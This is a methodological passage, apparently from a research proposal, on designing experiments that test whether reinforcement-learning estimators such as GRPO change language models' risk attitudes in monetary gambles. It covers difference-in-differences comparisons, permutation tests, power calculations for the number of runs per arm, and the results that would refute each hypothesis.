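$$\Delta=(\mathrm{CE}_{\text{GRPO}}-\mathrm{CE}_{\text{mean-only}})_{\text{money}}-(\mathrm{CE}_{\text{GRPO}}-\mathrm{CE}_{\text{mean-only}})_{\text{shuffled}}$$

In an invented example, certainty equivalents for the 10% gamble average 78% of expected value with GRPO and 97% with mean-only GRPO when the reward is money, and 90% and 92% when the rewards are shuffled. The gap is −19 percentage points with the money reward and −2 with shuffled rewards, so 2 of the 19 points appear even without an informative reward. The difference in differences is −17 points. The average gap across settings with informative rewards estimates the main effect of dividing by the standard deviation.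 Differences between the gaps are interactions, which show whether that effect depends on the reward or tasks.

Runs with the same seed can be paired across arms. Mao and colleagues used a permutation test for such pairs, which measures how often randomly flipping the sign of each difference would produce a total at least as extreme as the observed one. With five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so reaching the 5% level requires at least six pairs.

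The experimenter should name the main comparison before training begins. With 28 arms and several tests, some differences will look convincing by chance.

### How many runs each arm needs

Let $s$ be the standard deviation between runs of the same arm and $d$ the difference the experimenter wants to detect. With $n$ runs per arm, the difference between two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For 80% power at the 5% level, $d$ must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

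$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies this formula to accuracy scores with $s=5$ percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per arm, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99. Verma warns that $s$ must come from independent runs, because variation between checkpoints or test questions measures something else.

No published study reports how much certainty equivalents vary between reinforcement learning runs. The nearest guide is the variation in accuracy scores, which differs considerably between studies. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), programming scores varied by 0.7 to 1.0 points between runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the standard deviation across three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model was about 4.4 points, mainly because one run finished about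 8 points below the other two.

If variation is low ($s=1$) and the experimenter wants to detect a 2-point change in the certainty equivalent, the formula gives 16 × 1/4 = 4 runs per arm. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when there are so few runs. An ordinary t-test needs six per arm, so the full design would take 168 runs.

If variation is high ($s=4.4$), detecting the same 2-point change requires 16 × 19.36/4 ≈ 78 runs per arm, or 2,184 in total. Detecting a 5-point change requires 13 per arm, or 364 in total.

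Sixteen runs per arm would be a sensible compromise. The smallest detectable difference between two arms would then be $s$, and the design would take 448 runs. That is feasible for small models, since Mao and colleagues report 932 runs in their main experiments, mostly with 7-billion-parameter models. They reduced the computing resources needed by limiting each run to 500 updates and using LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

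Detecting an interaction takes more runs, about $32s^2/d^2$ per arm, because a difference in differences combines four averages instead of two. It makes sense to start with the four arms that test the division on money and shuffled rewards, and to give them extra runs.

A pilot can estimate $s$ only roughly. With four runs in each of two arms, the 95% interval extends from about 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate, so the calculated number of runs could be almost five times too low. Estimating variation without repeated runs can also mislead. Sengupta first inferred the noise from the spread of the effects themselves and got about six times the value that repeated runs later gave.

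Averages may also be a poor summary if most runs change little and a few change dramatically, as happened with random rewards, so the experimenter should plot every run. An estimator that makes one run in four extremely cautious has a different effect from one that makes every run slightly more cautious, even if the averages match.

### Results that would count against each view

Different certainty equivalents in models trained on money with PPO, RLOO and mean-only GRPO, compared at the same distance from the starting model, would be evidence against the claim that the baseline has no effect. The gap would also have to persist with longer training, to rule out unlucky early draws as the cause.

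If the division matters, models trained with GRPO and mean-only GRPO should make opposite choices on long shots. This view is wrong if the models choose alike on the original and mirrored menus and the interval around their difference excludes any sizeable effect. If they differ on those menus but not on the transfer tests, the division changes what a model learns about particular gambles without creating a general risk preference.

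Comparing the two RS-GRPO arms is the clearest test of whether a risk attitude in the training objective carries over to choices about money. If their certainty equivalents are equal after training, with narrow uncertainty intervals, that would be strong evidence against transfer from mathematics to money.

If rewards, data and tasks matter most, certainty equivalents should differ more between rows of the design than between estimators within a row. That view would be wrong if switching from mean-only GRPO to GRPO moved certainty equivalents as much as switching the reward from money to its square root. The comparison depends on how strong each change is, since a more sharply curved reward would have a larger effect.

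The sceptic expects decisiveness to rise and certainty equivalents not to change. If certainty equivalents shifted consistently across several methods, and by more than they do under shuffled rewards, that would refute the sceptic's account for the arms where it happened. If the mathematics arms and the arm that rewards choosing the higher expected value moved towards risk neutrality by the same amount, better calculation would be a plausible common cause.

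### Limits for frontier models

Even a clear result would apply most directly to small models with short training runs. Frontier developers train for far longer, on private data, and may combine several rewards and specialist models, so an effect that is barely visible after 500 updates could grow or disappear. Many frontier models also come close to maximizing expected value already, so a change would be harder to detect on simple menus.

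The design also cannot show what caused a particular frontier model's risk preferences. Only the model's developer could repeat the relevant training stage with another estimator. Outside researchers could give the price lists to successive releases, but, as with Olmo 3, they could not tell which part of the training caused any difference between them.
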